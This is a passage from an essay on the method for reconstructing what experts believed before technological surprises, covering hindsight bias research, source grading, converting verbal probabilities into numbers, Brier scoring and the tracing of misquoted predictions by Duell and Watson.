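# Reconstructing what experts believed before major technological surprises

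## Why memory is a poor guide to what people once expected

A technological surprise is an advance that came much earlier, or in a much stronger form, than most informed people expected. Common examples are powered flight in 1903, nuclear fission at the end of 1938, the transistor in 1947 and the accurate computer prediction of protein structures in 2020. Historians study these episodes for their own sake. Forecasters also want to know how much warning they gave, because that could help them judge how much warning the next breakthrough will give, for instance in artificial intelligence.

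Finding out what people expected before a technological surprise is hard because every witness a historian can interview already knows the outcome, and so does the historian. Psychologists call the resulting distortion hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it. The research covers young and old people in many parts of the world, and subjects including labour disputes, terrorist attacks and medical diagnosis.

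### What the experiments found

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure episode, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating that one of the endings had happened, a different ending for each group. The sentence was false for three of those four groups, so Fischhoff could see how being told an ending affected judgement, whether or not it had really happened.

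Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four possible endings each. For all 24 endings, students who had read that the ending happened gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points and the largest was 23.4. In one run, students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21% and 38%.

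Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed how important they judged the evidence to be. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of importance, students given no ending rated this detail 4.28, those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

A rise of this kind need not be a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, the chance of blue on the next draw is 50%. If that draw comes up blue, it is reasonable to think that blue had been slightly more likely than 50% all along. Similarly, someone who learns that an aeroplane flew has learned something about aeroplanes. The problem arises when people cannot set the new knowledge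 aside, which Fischhoff tested in his other two experiments. He gave 80 students the passages with endings and told them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. The rise was still 9.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from the original effect. Another 94 students had a task much like a historian's, guessing how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and the rise was 8.7 points.

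Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth went on to test whether people can remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. They did not tell the students that a memory test would follow. Some time after the trips, they asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

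About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, which is hard to tell from chance. Even so, most of the students' surprise was lost from memory. By their own account, 10% of the events to which they had originally given no chance went on to happen, but hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened.

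Experts seem to remember their forecasts no better than other people do, though the evidence here is anecdotal. A column in the *Independent*, *I thought Sunak would be PM*, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts in 1988 how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. In 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. On average, they remembered giving a probability 31 percentage points higher than they actually had, and one expert who had said 20% remembered saying 70%.

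Memory can also err in the opposite direction, with people understating how much they expected an event that never happened. A comic book had spread a prophecy that a great disaster would strike Japan on 5 July 2025. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, questioned the same 318 people two days before the date and five days after it. Their average belief on a seven-point scale was 2.18 beforehand, but the average they later recalled was 1.89. They also remembered less anxiety and less stockpiling than they had reported. Few of them had believed the prophecy strongly, so their recalled belief could not be much lower, but the result suggests that people who once expected a technology that never came may forget having expected it.

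Attempts to replicate the 1975 paper have had mixed results, with one success and two failures listed in an online atlas of repeated studies, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the paper's second experiment with 890 people and found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations between those who knew the ending and those who did not. When they repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people, the gap was 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, ran the second experiment from the 1975 paper with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. The gap across all their comparisons combined was 0.12. The other listed failure, by Pinto in 2024, has the same added questions about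 depression as Seda's study and nearly the same summary, so it may well be the same project.

This leaves the size of the effect uncertain when people imagine not knowing the outcome of a short story in which they have no personal stake. An interview with a retired scientist looks much more like the Nixon study or Tetlock's follow-up, where people tried to recall an opinion they had really held. There is less evidence from such tests, but it is consistent.

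Trying to avoid hindsight bias does not seem to help. In his review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff (2025), who started the field, writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might. A careful witness who promises to set the outcome aside is in the same position as the 80 students who tried to do so and still moved by 9.2 points.

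### Records made before, recollections made after

Researchers can avoid this problem by sorting evidence according to when it was produced. A real-time record is a document made before the outcome was known and unaltered since, such as a letter, a notebook page, a budget request or a dated forecast. A recollection is a statement, made after the outcome was known, about a past belief. Memoirs, oral histories and prize lectures are full of recollections.

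An invented example shows how much a person's recollection can differ from what they expected at the time. Marta Lind, an engineer at a lighting company, writes to a colleague in March 1926 that a practical cold-light lamp has "perhaps one chance in ten" of appearing before she retires. A rival firm demonstrates one in 1929. In 1955 Lind tells an interviewer that the principle had been clear since a 1924 experiment and that everyone in the field felt the lamp was close.

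Lind may have been sincere in 1955. The 1924 experiment did take place, and its result pointed towards the lamp. But in 1926 it was one result among many, and she gave it little weight, just as the readers who weren't told the outcome gave little weight to the British officers' caution. A historian who had only the interview would conclude that the lamp surprised nobody.

The letter has faults too. Lind may have wanted to put her colleague off the subject, and people often write gloomily to friends in the same week that they write hopefully to their funders. But a letter written in 1926 can't have been influenced by the events of 1929. Recollections are still useful for learning who talked to whom and which papers to look for. However, no standard correction, such as subtracting ten points, can recover the original belief from a remembered one, because the errors can go in either direction.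 Hindsight bias makes people remember more foresight than they had, while the pleasure of a good story can make a successful inventor remember less, as may have happened with Wilbur Wright's remembered despair of 1901.

### Signals and noise

Even a complete set of real-time records leaves a problem, because the reader already knows which ones to look at. Roberta Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of the Japanese attack in December 1941. She worked entirely from public documents, though the National Security Agency delayed publication for years, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. Fischhoff later wrote in *Judgment and Decision Making* that her book had strongly influenced his research.

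Wohlstetter called the clues to Japanese intentions signals, and the mass of routine or irrelevant information around them noise. American officials had collected and circulated signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but this doesn't show whether a reasonable person could have picked them out at the time. She wrote that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the ...". Applied to technology, a signal is a fact observable at the time that should have changed the estimated chance or date of the breakthrough. Noise includes the promising results and confident announcements that led nowhere.

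Later writers extended her account to claim that adequate warnings always exist before a disaster and that somebody ignores them. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested this claim on declassified US State Department cables from 1973 to 1979, about 14,000 on Afghanistan and 31,000 on Iran. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the fall of the Shah in Iran were both famous surprises of 1979. The researchers used a language model to represent the meaning of each cable as a list of numbers, then flagged the cables in each 90-day window whose numbers were far from all the others. These unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period, when nothing much followed, although they should have become more common before the shocks if warning signals accumulate. Cables about student protests in Iran stood out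 in 1973 and 1976, but the protests faded.

A second test found somewhat more. Abrupt shifts in the overall content of the cables became more frequent as 1979 approached, although they were no larger than earlier ones. Neither result is strong evidence, because the researchers ran no formal significance tests and an unusual cable is only a crude proxy for a warning. One of the most unusual cables was about dried apricots. The design is still the right one, because a fact that precedes a breakthrough means little until someone counts how often similar facts appeared and no breakthrough followed. Histories of famous breakthroughs cover only selected cases and never make that count.

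### What seemed important at the time

Researchers have also used the same archive to study whether people can tell which of their own documents will matter. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even an "ideal chronicler", who knew everything that had happened so far, could not tell which events would matter, because that depends on what happens later. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) describes how the historian Matthew Connelly, the social scientist Duncan Watts and their colleagues tested this on almost two million State Department cables from 1973 to 1979. Decades after the cables were sent, government historians chose 1,723 of them, just under 0.1%, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

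The team measured how important a cable had seemed to its senders by combining 22 of its markings into a single score. These included its secrecy, its urgency and whether the president or the secretary of state was supposed to see it. The team also built a rough version of Danto's chronicler, a machine-learning model with access to the full text and all the markings. It was trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and then predicted their choices for 1979.

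The comparison uses the F1 score, which is 1 when a method flags every cable that the historians chose and no others, and falls towards 0 as misses and false alarms increase. The senders' markings scored 0.05 over the whole period. For 1979 alone, they scored about 0.04 and the model scored 0.14. Historians chose 168 of some 322,000 cables from that year. The markings flagged 770 cables and got 17 right, while the model flagged 200 and got 27 right.

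The diplomats had some sense of which cables would matter. When the team mixed equal numbers of cables that historians had chosen and cables they had not, the diplomats' markings scored 0.86. But important documents are rare, and if only one in a thousand will matter, even a decent sense of importance produces mostly false alarms. Some documents gave no hint of their later importance. One cable the historians chose was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It had an administrative label and no secrecy marking, and the model gave it the second-lowest score of any chosen cable.

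The scores probably understate both methods, because historians tend to print one cable out of several on the same event. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had flagged correctly, and counting those as hits would raise its score to 0.24. The sociologist Emily Erikson pointed out to Scientific American that the choice of cables also reflects the judgement of a few historians. Importance is also different from probability, so these scores do not measure how well anyone forecast an event.

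Historians choose documents for their bearing on what happened later, so the documents in a standard history are a poor sample of what people were reading and writing at the time. Someone who wants to know what physicists expected of nuclear energy in 1935, and who reads only the letters reprinted in histories of the bomb, will greatly overestimate how many of them foresaw it.

### What a good reconstruction delivers

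The usual claim that "experts thought it was impossible" leaves out which experts, when, how sure they were and how anyone knows. A good reconstruction shows the range of beliefs across named groups, with dates and evidence for each.

An entry for the invented lamp might read as follows. In the spring of 1926, six engineers at two firms were working on cold light. One wrote in a letter that the chance of success within her career was one in ten. Two were asking their directors for money to build a prototype within two years, and their budget requests survive. The other three left no record from that time of what they expected. University physicists reviewed the field that year in two published articles and expected no lamp before the 1940s. A second entry, for the autumn of 1928, would show who had changed their mind by then and after which result. Both entries would list the expectations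 of the three engineers who left no record as unknown, even if all three later published memoirs.

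## Choosing the event, the date and the people, and measuring their belief

The entry for the invented lamp depends on how the researcher defines a cold-light lamp, which dates they examine, whose opinions they collect and how they turn those opinions into numbers. They should record these choices before reading the archive. Otherwise, because they know what happened, they could adjust the definitions until they get the result they expect, perhaps without noticing.

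### The event threshold

The event threshold is the exact achievement that counts as the breakthrough. For flight, it could be a short powered hop or a controlled flight, and for protein structure prediction it is a level of accuracy.

Suppose the rival firm's lamp of 1929 glowed for twenty minutes on a laboratory bench, and shops did not sell one until 1941. In 1926 the university physicists expected no lamp before the 1940s. They were right if the threshold is a lamp on sale, but off by at least eleven years if it is the bench demonstration. "Nobody expected it" is false even for the demonstration, because two engineers were asking for money to build a prototype within two years. Marta Lind's "one chance in ten" referred to a practical lamp, so it shows only that she thought a demonstration was at least that likely.

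Small differences in definition also change the answers of living experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them when machines would do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. The two events look almost identical, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. But only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the second came after questions about particular jobs. A historian who found only one of these forecasts in an archive, and applied it to the other event, could be wrong by about 70 years about what the field expected.

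A threshold is too vague if people who know the whole story can't agree on whether the event happened. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, ran into this problem with political forecasts, such as one about Iran "backing down" over its nuclear programme. They asked independent raters whether each forecast event had occurred. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. A threshold is too specific if only the eventual winner's machine could have met it, which suggests that someone wrote the definition afterwards.

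### The dates

Measuring belief at several dates shows whether opinion was moving. A reasonable set is ten years, five years, one year and one month before the event, with the same question at each date, such as the chance of a demonstration within the next ten years. In the AI surveys, for example, the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Someone who sampled only the first two would think that expert opinion hardly ever changed.

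Researchers can now collect such a series as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records who answer questions in repeated waves. Both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before the spring 2026 wave. For older technologies, a historian must assemble the series from whatever people happened to write.

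Printed sources are less reliable for dates close to the breakthrough, because a journal article that appeared one month before it may record what its author thought a year earlier. The researcher can spot this delay when the author seems unaware of a result they had already discussed in a letter. Counting back from the breakthrough is also a problem, since nobody in 1919 knew the lamp was ten years away. A comparison case, meaning an advance that people expected but that came late or never, may have no arrival date to count back from. The researcher then has to use the same calendar dates for the successes and the failures.

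Asking for a chance rather than a date can also change a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the chance of a milestone by given years, and the other half for the years at which the chance would reach given levels. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Old documents contain both dates, such as "not before the 1940s", and chances, such as "one chance in ten before I retire". If most of the pessimists in a collection gave chances and most of the optimists gave dates, some of their disagreement may come from the wording.

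### The people

Five groups are worth keeping apart. The inner circle consists of people working directly on the problem, with access to unpublished results. Adjacent experts are recognised specialists in the wider field who are not working on the problem. The other three groups are scientists from other fields, the press and public, and funders. For the lamp, the six engineers are the inner circle and the university physicists are adjacent experts. People are grouped by what they were doing on the chosen date, so a physicist who joined one of the firms in 1928 still counts as an adjacent expert in 1926, even if the lamp later made them famous.

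The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that the people who produce knowledge are well aware of its weaknesses, while those who are committed to a technology but slightly further from the work feel the least uncertainty. But Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than some users to see the faults in their own models. So a historian can't take a funder's optimism as a sign of what the engineers thought, or assume that the engineers were the best judges.

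People are also unreliable judges of what their colleagues believe. The AI researchers' forecasts varied widely, yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about timing, 44% answered "not much". A letter containing "everyone here thinks it hopeless" is therefore weak evidence of what the author's colleagues believed, though it may be good evidence of what the author believed.

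Professional forecasters have confused the two as well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI progress. It reported the average answer for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake by comparing the question with the published claim. The institute changed its wording to match the question, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The same comparison works for old questionnaires if the original question survives.

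A group's result is fragile if it depends on one talkative member. The researcher can test this by removing each person in turn.

### Impossible, far off or useless

Suppose a physicist wrote in 1926 that cold light would "never replace the bulb". This could mean that the laws of physics forbid a cold-light lamp, that nobody then alive would see one, or that one would work but cost too much to be useful. The 1929 demonstration proves the first belief wrong and makes the second look wrong about timing. It does not count against the third, which is about the lamp's value rather than the chance of someone making it. Popular lists of failed predictions tend to mix all three kinds of belief.

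Even with clear instructions, people sometimes confuse feasibility with adoption. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but suspected that some still thought an occupation counted as automated only if employers adopted the machines. With old documents, the usual sign of this confusion is that somebody has cut a condition from the quotation, such as "at any reasonable price". Another sign is that a person who supposedly thought the technology impossible was arguing about manufacturing costs a month later.

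### Turning words into ranges

Most people in the past did not express their beliefs as numbers, and their words may convey little about the odds they had in mind. Sherman Kent gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In March 1951, his office at the CIA issued an estimate calling a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds this meant, and was jolted when Kent said about 65%. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

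Kent then proposed fixed ranges for a few phrases. He wanted "possible" to carry no odds, because analysts needed a word for things they could neither rule out nor estimate. For the same reason, he didn't want anyone to strengthen it with words like "serious". In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, another analyst, David Wark, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials to put numbers on such phrases. They largely agreed about "probably", but common answers for "possibly" ran from 10% to 80%. The policy officials tended to give lower numbers than the analysts.

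Kucharski's *CAPphrase* is a much larger collection, with answers from over 5,000 people who took an online quiz. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how much their answers differed on each of 19 phrases. The table compares some of these results with Kent's scale and the answers of Wark's analysts.

| Phrase | Kent's range | Wark: most common answer (share within 10 points of it) | Thimons: median (middle 80% of answers) |
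|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 90% (99%) | 95% (90–99%) |
| Probable | 63–87% | 75% (90%) | 75% (60–85%) |
| "Serious" (Wark) or "realistic" (Thimons) possibility | to be avoided | 60% (49%) | 60% (25–80%) |
| Possibly, could happen | no odds | 50% (53%) | 40% (15–60%) |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% (80%) | 20% (5–30%) |
| Remote chance | under 5% in ordinary speech | not asked | 5% (1–20%) |

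The last row would cover the "ten per cent" that the physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly gave when a colleague asked what he meant by a remote possibility. Flat denials need a range too. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compared 20 studies and found that "impossible" averaged about 1%. Adding "very" roughly halved the distance to 0% or 100%, so if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" means about 10%. Average meanings were fairly stable across groups of people, apart from "possible", and the studies found little change over 20 years. This gives some support for applying the averages to statements from the 1950s, but no one surveyed readers in 1900. Kucharski's volunteers were mostly British or American and highly educated, so they may not represent a German chemist writing in 1938 well.

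Official probability scales help only when the writer was using one. *Likely* covers 66–100% on the scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% on NATO's, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Readers often ignore such scales. In an experiment with 924 people, reported in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), readers' interpretations matched the US intelligence scale 32% of the time without any guide and 66% of the time when the numbers appeared in brackets beside the words. Coders rating old letters should likewise have the ranges in front of them.

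Vague times need the same treatment as vague chances. When Wark asked what "next few years" meant, 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five. Explicit numbers are also less exact than they look. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half the estimates in the quiz were multiples of ten. Lind's "one chance in ten" could therefore easily mean 7% or 14%.

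The researcher should keep the whole range of probabilities that a word like "unlikely" could mean and run the analysis at both ends. If the experts look foolish when "unlikely" means 5% and sensible when it means 30%, the finding depends on how the researcher converted the word into a number.

### Inferring belief from what people paid

An interviewer can measure a living forecaster's probability by offering a choice between two bets. In *If you say something is "likely", how likely do people think it is?*, Stephen quotes a version in which someone chooses whether to win $1 million if a product fails to launch or if they draw a green marble from a jar of 25 green and 75 blue marbles. Someone who prefers to bet on the failure must think its chance is above 25%. The interviewer then changes the mix until they have no preference, and the share of green marbles at that point is their probability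 of failure.

The dead can't choose between jars, but some of them spent money. Suppose that in 1926 the director of a lighting company pays a cost c of $20,000 for a lamp project, and that success would bring a prize worth V, or $400,000. If the director thinks the project has a chance p of winning the prize, its expected return is p × V. A director who cares only about money will pay only if

p × V ≥ c, and therefore p ≥ c/V.

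Here c/V is 20,000/400,000, or 5%. This is a minimum, so the director may have thought success nearly certain. The chance that someone would make the lamp could be higher still, since a rival might succeed even if this project failed.

Other motives lower the minimum. Suppose the project brings prestige or satisfies the director's curiosity even if it fails, and that this is worth b. The condition becomes p × V + b ≥ c, so p ≥ (c − b)/V. If b is $15,000, the minimum falls to 1.25%. If b is $20,000 or more, the payment doesn't constrain p. The minimum also falls if the project serves as insurance. If success would also save the company from losing $1.6 million to a rival, the stake rises to $2 million and the minimum falls to 1%. A nervous director might pay at even lower odds, just as householders pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

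The value of V has to be what the director believed it to be in 1926. Using the lamp's later profits reintroduces hindsight and, if those profits were larger than anyone had hoped, overstates the director's doubt.

Refusals are harder to interpret. A director who turned down the same $20,000 project may have thought the lamp unlikely, with a 3% chance of a $400,000 prize (worth $12,000 on average), or nearly useless, with a 50% chance of a $30,000 prize (worth $15,000). The director might also have had no money left, or have planned to buy a licence once somebody else had done the work.

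If the implied chance is above 100%, or far above what the sponsor wrote in private, the calculation is missing something, usually another motive.

### Coders who do not know the outcome

Someone still has to interpret each statement, and a person who knows the lamp worked may read "fair prospects" more generously than one who does not. Lehner and colleagues split the work so that no one judged both the forecast and its outcome. They took 237 forecast events from 14 political documents. Readers gave the probability they thought each document conveyed and were told to leave out their own opinion. The raters who decided whether the events had happened never saw the documents.

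Three people read all the documents. The researchers measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in the numbers that comes from differences between the statements rather than between the readers. It is 1 when everyone gives identical numbers. The result was 0.70, so the readers agreed fairly well but were far from interchangeable. One reader's average was 71% and another's was 62%, so a study with only one reader could have produced an average nine points higher or lower, depending on the reader.

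For 11 of the documents, the forecast period had ended before the readers began, so they could have known the outcomes. Hindsight bias should have made those forecasts look unusually accurate, by widening the gap in average probability between events that happened and events that did not. Among documents from the same publisher, the gap was instead smaller when readers worked afterwards (15 points) than when they worked in advance (37 points). But the comparison involved different years and only three documents read in advance, so it can't rule out hindsight bias.

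Famous inventions are a harder case because every coder knows that aeroplanes fly. A researcher can replace the device with "the machine", remove names and dates, and mix in statements about inventions that never worked. Wark similarly changed the names of people and countries in his test sentences so that readers would not be swayed by their politics. Coders can also state their own view first, which may help them keep it separate from the view they are coding. In one study, five analysts did this before inferring forecasts from US intelligence reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...*, criticised that study on other grounds.

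Researchers can check whether the disguise worked by asking coders afterwards which invention they thought the statements described. A stronger test is to give the undisguised statements to a second set of coders. If their numbers are higher than the first set's for the successes and lower for the failures, knowing the outcome has affected the coding, and the difference measures how much.

### Scoring the probabilities

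Once beliefs are expressed as probabilities, the Brier score measures how close they came to what happened. Glenn Brier devised it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. The score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 1 for forecasts that were always certain and always wrong. Brier's original version also counted the error on the probability that the event would not happen, which doubles every score.

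Suppose that a physicist in 1926 gave these chances for four advances by 1936.

| Advance | Chance given | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-light lamp demonstrated | 10% | yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| Homes powered by wireless | 70% | no | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Picture telephones in most homes | 20% | no | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Sound films in most cinemas | 80% | yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |

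The squares add up to 1.38, and dividing by four gives 0.345. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better. If the physicist had written "unlikely" for the lamp, reading the word as 5% to 30% would give a score between 0.27 and 0.37. Every score in that range is worse than 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which of those probabilities we choose.

A researcher can't judge a forecaster from four forecasts, let alone one. The lamp's arrival does not by itself show that the physicist was wrong to give it a 10% chance, because events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten. With more forecasts, the researcher can also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. In Lehner's documents, 41 of the 51 events given that chance happened, or 80%.

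The choice of forecasts can distort the score badly. Lehner and colleagues noticed that the documents they studied mostly covered hard questions and described events that the writers thought likely. About 61% of the probabilities lay between 70% and 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only such forecasts would get a mediocre error score, so Brier scores are a fair comparison only for people who judged the same events. Because writers mostly described events they thought likely, experts who thought an invention improbable may also never have mentioned it.

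Scoring only famous breakthroughs is worse, because it rewards anyone who believed in everything. An enthusiast who gave every proposed invention a 90% chance scores an excellent 0.01 on the lamp, but averages 0.73 once nine proposals that came to nothing are included. A sceptic who said 10% each time scores 0.81 on the lamp but averages 0.09 across all ten.

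## Finding the sources and testing the quotations

The physicist's score of 0.345 would mean nothing if the physicist had never given those four chances. Several of the best-known failed forecasts about technology have this problem. They were misquoted or made up, and writers keep copying them from each other without looking for the original document.

### What each kind of source can show

Laboratory notebooks are the closest thing to a daily record of what someone tried. But scientists seldom write down their odds of success, so the researcher has to infer what they believed from what they did. An engineer who repeats a failed experiment for a third week presumably still has some hope. Private letters are a better source of opinions, especially a long correspondence such as the one between the Wright brothers and the engineer Octave Chanute.

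Grant proposals show what applicants planned to do and how soon, but applicants have an incentive to sound hopeful. Budgets show what an organisation was willing to spend, which is only indirect evidence of what it expected. Referee reports often contain the bluntest doubts in an archive, because referees expect few people to read them. But a referee who writes "this will not work" may be doubting only the applicant's method.

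A patent records a design and a date, but it doesn't show that the inventor expected a working device soon, since people also file patents to block rivals. Review articles show what recognised specialists were willing to publish under their own names. Recorded conference discussions show where experts still disagreed, although editors may let speakers revise their remarks before printing.

Newspapers have exact dates and show what the public heard. They are weaker evidence of a scientist's opinion because a reporter chose and shortened the scientist's words, as with Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine". Researchers can use oral histories to learn who knew whom and where to look for papers, but these interviews record what people remembered later.

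The table gives a simple grading scale, with examples from the invented lamp.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dated private document by the person who held the belief | Marta Lind's letter of March 1926 |
| 2 | Dated confidential document by someone with something to gain | The two engineers' budget requests |
| 3 | Dated public statement in the person's own words | The university physicists' articles |
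| 4 | Another person's report of the words, written at the time | A newspaper account of a lecture in 1926 |
| 5 | Recollection by the person or a witness | Lind's interview of 1955 |
| 6 | Quotation with no traceable source | "Experts called cold light impossible" |

If a statement has a low grade, the researcher should first run the analysis without it and then see whether adding it changes the answer, because the statement could still be true.

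The best first step in testing a quotation is to find its earliest appearance, because a line that first turns up decades after the speaker's death rarely deserves more work. The next steps are to establish the exact date and then the original wording, which often includes a qualification that later copies dropped. If the quotation passes these checks, the researcher can read the surrounding text and ask who the audience was and what the speaker wanted from them.

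### The patent commissioner

Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents, supposedly urged President McKinley in 1899 to close the Patent Office because "everything that can be invented has been invented". The TRW Corporation printed the line in full-page magazine advertisements in 1985, and a retired General Electric librarian wrote to ask for the source. Sass (1989) reports in *A Patently False Patent Myth* that TRW referred the librarian to two books. One, from 1984, had copied the line from the other, from 1981, which gave no source.

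Duell's real report for 1899 is only a few pages long. In it he asked Congress to help improve the patent system and reported that the number of patents had grown from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899.

Other researchers have since found older versions. Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, lists a 1976 newspaper column that already included McKinley and the year 1899. Before that, a 1920 children's sermon quoted a resignation letter of 1833, a 1939 newspaper dated the resignation to 1883, and a 1957 newspaper dated it to 1836. The exact words appear in *Punch's Almanack* for 1899 as a joke, spoken by an office boy at a publisher's. They don't appear in the oldest version of the story, which O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found in a New York journal of December 1883. In that version, an unnamed patent examiner had decided about forty years earlier that invention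 was nearly finished, and had resigned to paint portraits.

The closest thing to a real source is the report for 1843 by an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote that the progress of the arts "seems to presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Sass reads this as a flourish about how fast patents were arriving, rather than a prediction, because Ellsworth went on to list fields in which he expected more of them. Ellsworth did resign in 1845, but he gave private business as the reason. The online encyclopedia entry *Things Are Clearer with Hindsight* still presents the Duell version as fact.

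### Five computers

Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. An early version appeared in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in May 1965, nine years after Watson's death. That version dated his estimate to the early 1950s rather than 1943, and applied it to the American economy rather than the world market.

IBM says people misunderstood a remark by his son, Thomas Watson Jr. Shapiro's *Our Daily Bleg* quotes the company's account of a stockholders' meeting on 28 April 1953, where Watson Jr. described taking plans for the IBM 701 to some 20 organisations. The company had expected five orders from the trip and got 18. If this is the origin, the famous forecast of world demand began as an estimate of orders for one model on one sales trip.

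Even the guess of five orders is a recollection. Watson Jr. gave it to shareholders after 18 orders had come in, and a low expectation made that result sound better. His autobiography later gave different figures for the early response, 11 firm takers and 10 more prospects. IBM's planning papers from before the trip would be much better evidence.

People did underestimate the demand for computers, and some of the evidence is good. Charles Galton Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote in 1946 that it was "very possible" that one machine would be enough for the whole country. IBM forecast sales of 50 for its 650 model and produced nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum. The book *Reckoners* quotes Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's first computers, as saying in 1956 that it would be "the most amazing coincidence" he had ever encountered if the same basic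 logic could serve for both differential equations and department-store bills. By then the British catering firm Lyons had adapted a scientific computer from Cambridge for its office work.

Other examples are weaker. LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* quotes Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician, as estimating in 1950 that Britain needed its three computers and perhaps one in Scotland. Lord Bowden, who had worked in the early computer industry, recalled in 1970 that Hartree thought three would be enough and that nobody else would ever need one. The versions disagree about Scotland, so at least one is probably inexact. A biographical article, also called *Douglas Hartree*, quotes him telling an interviewer that the implications were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". Hartree may have believed both, since a few shared machines could still change a great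 deal. A researcher who wants his opinion in 1951 can read the papers he gave in Sydney that August, printed in CSIRO's *Proceedings of Conference on Automatic Computing Machines* (1952).

Statements about general opinion need the same care. *The Entrance of IBM*, from History of Computer Communications, cites *Business Week* for the claim that people in 1950 thought eight or ten computers would satisfy everyone. The magazine printed this in 1963, when the United States already had thousands of them.

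### The end of physics

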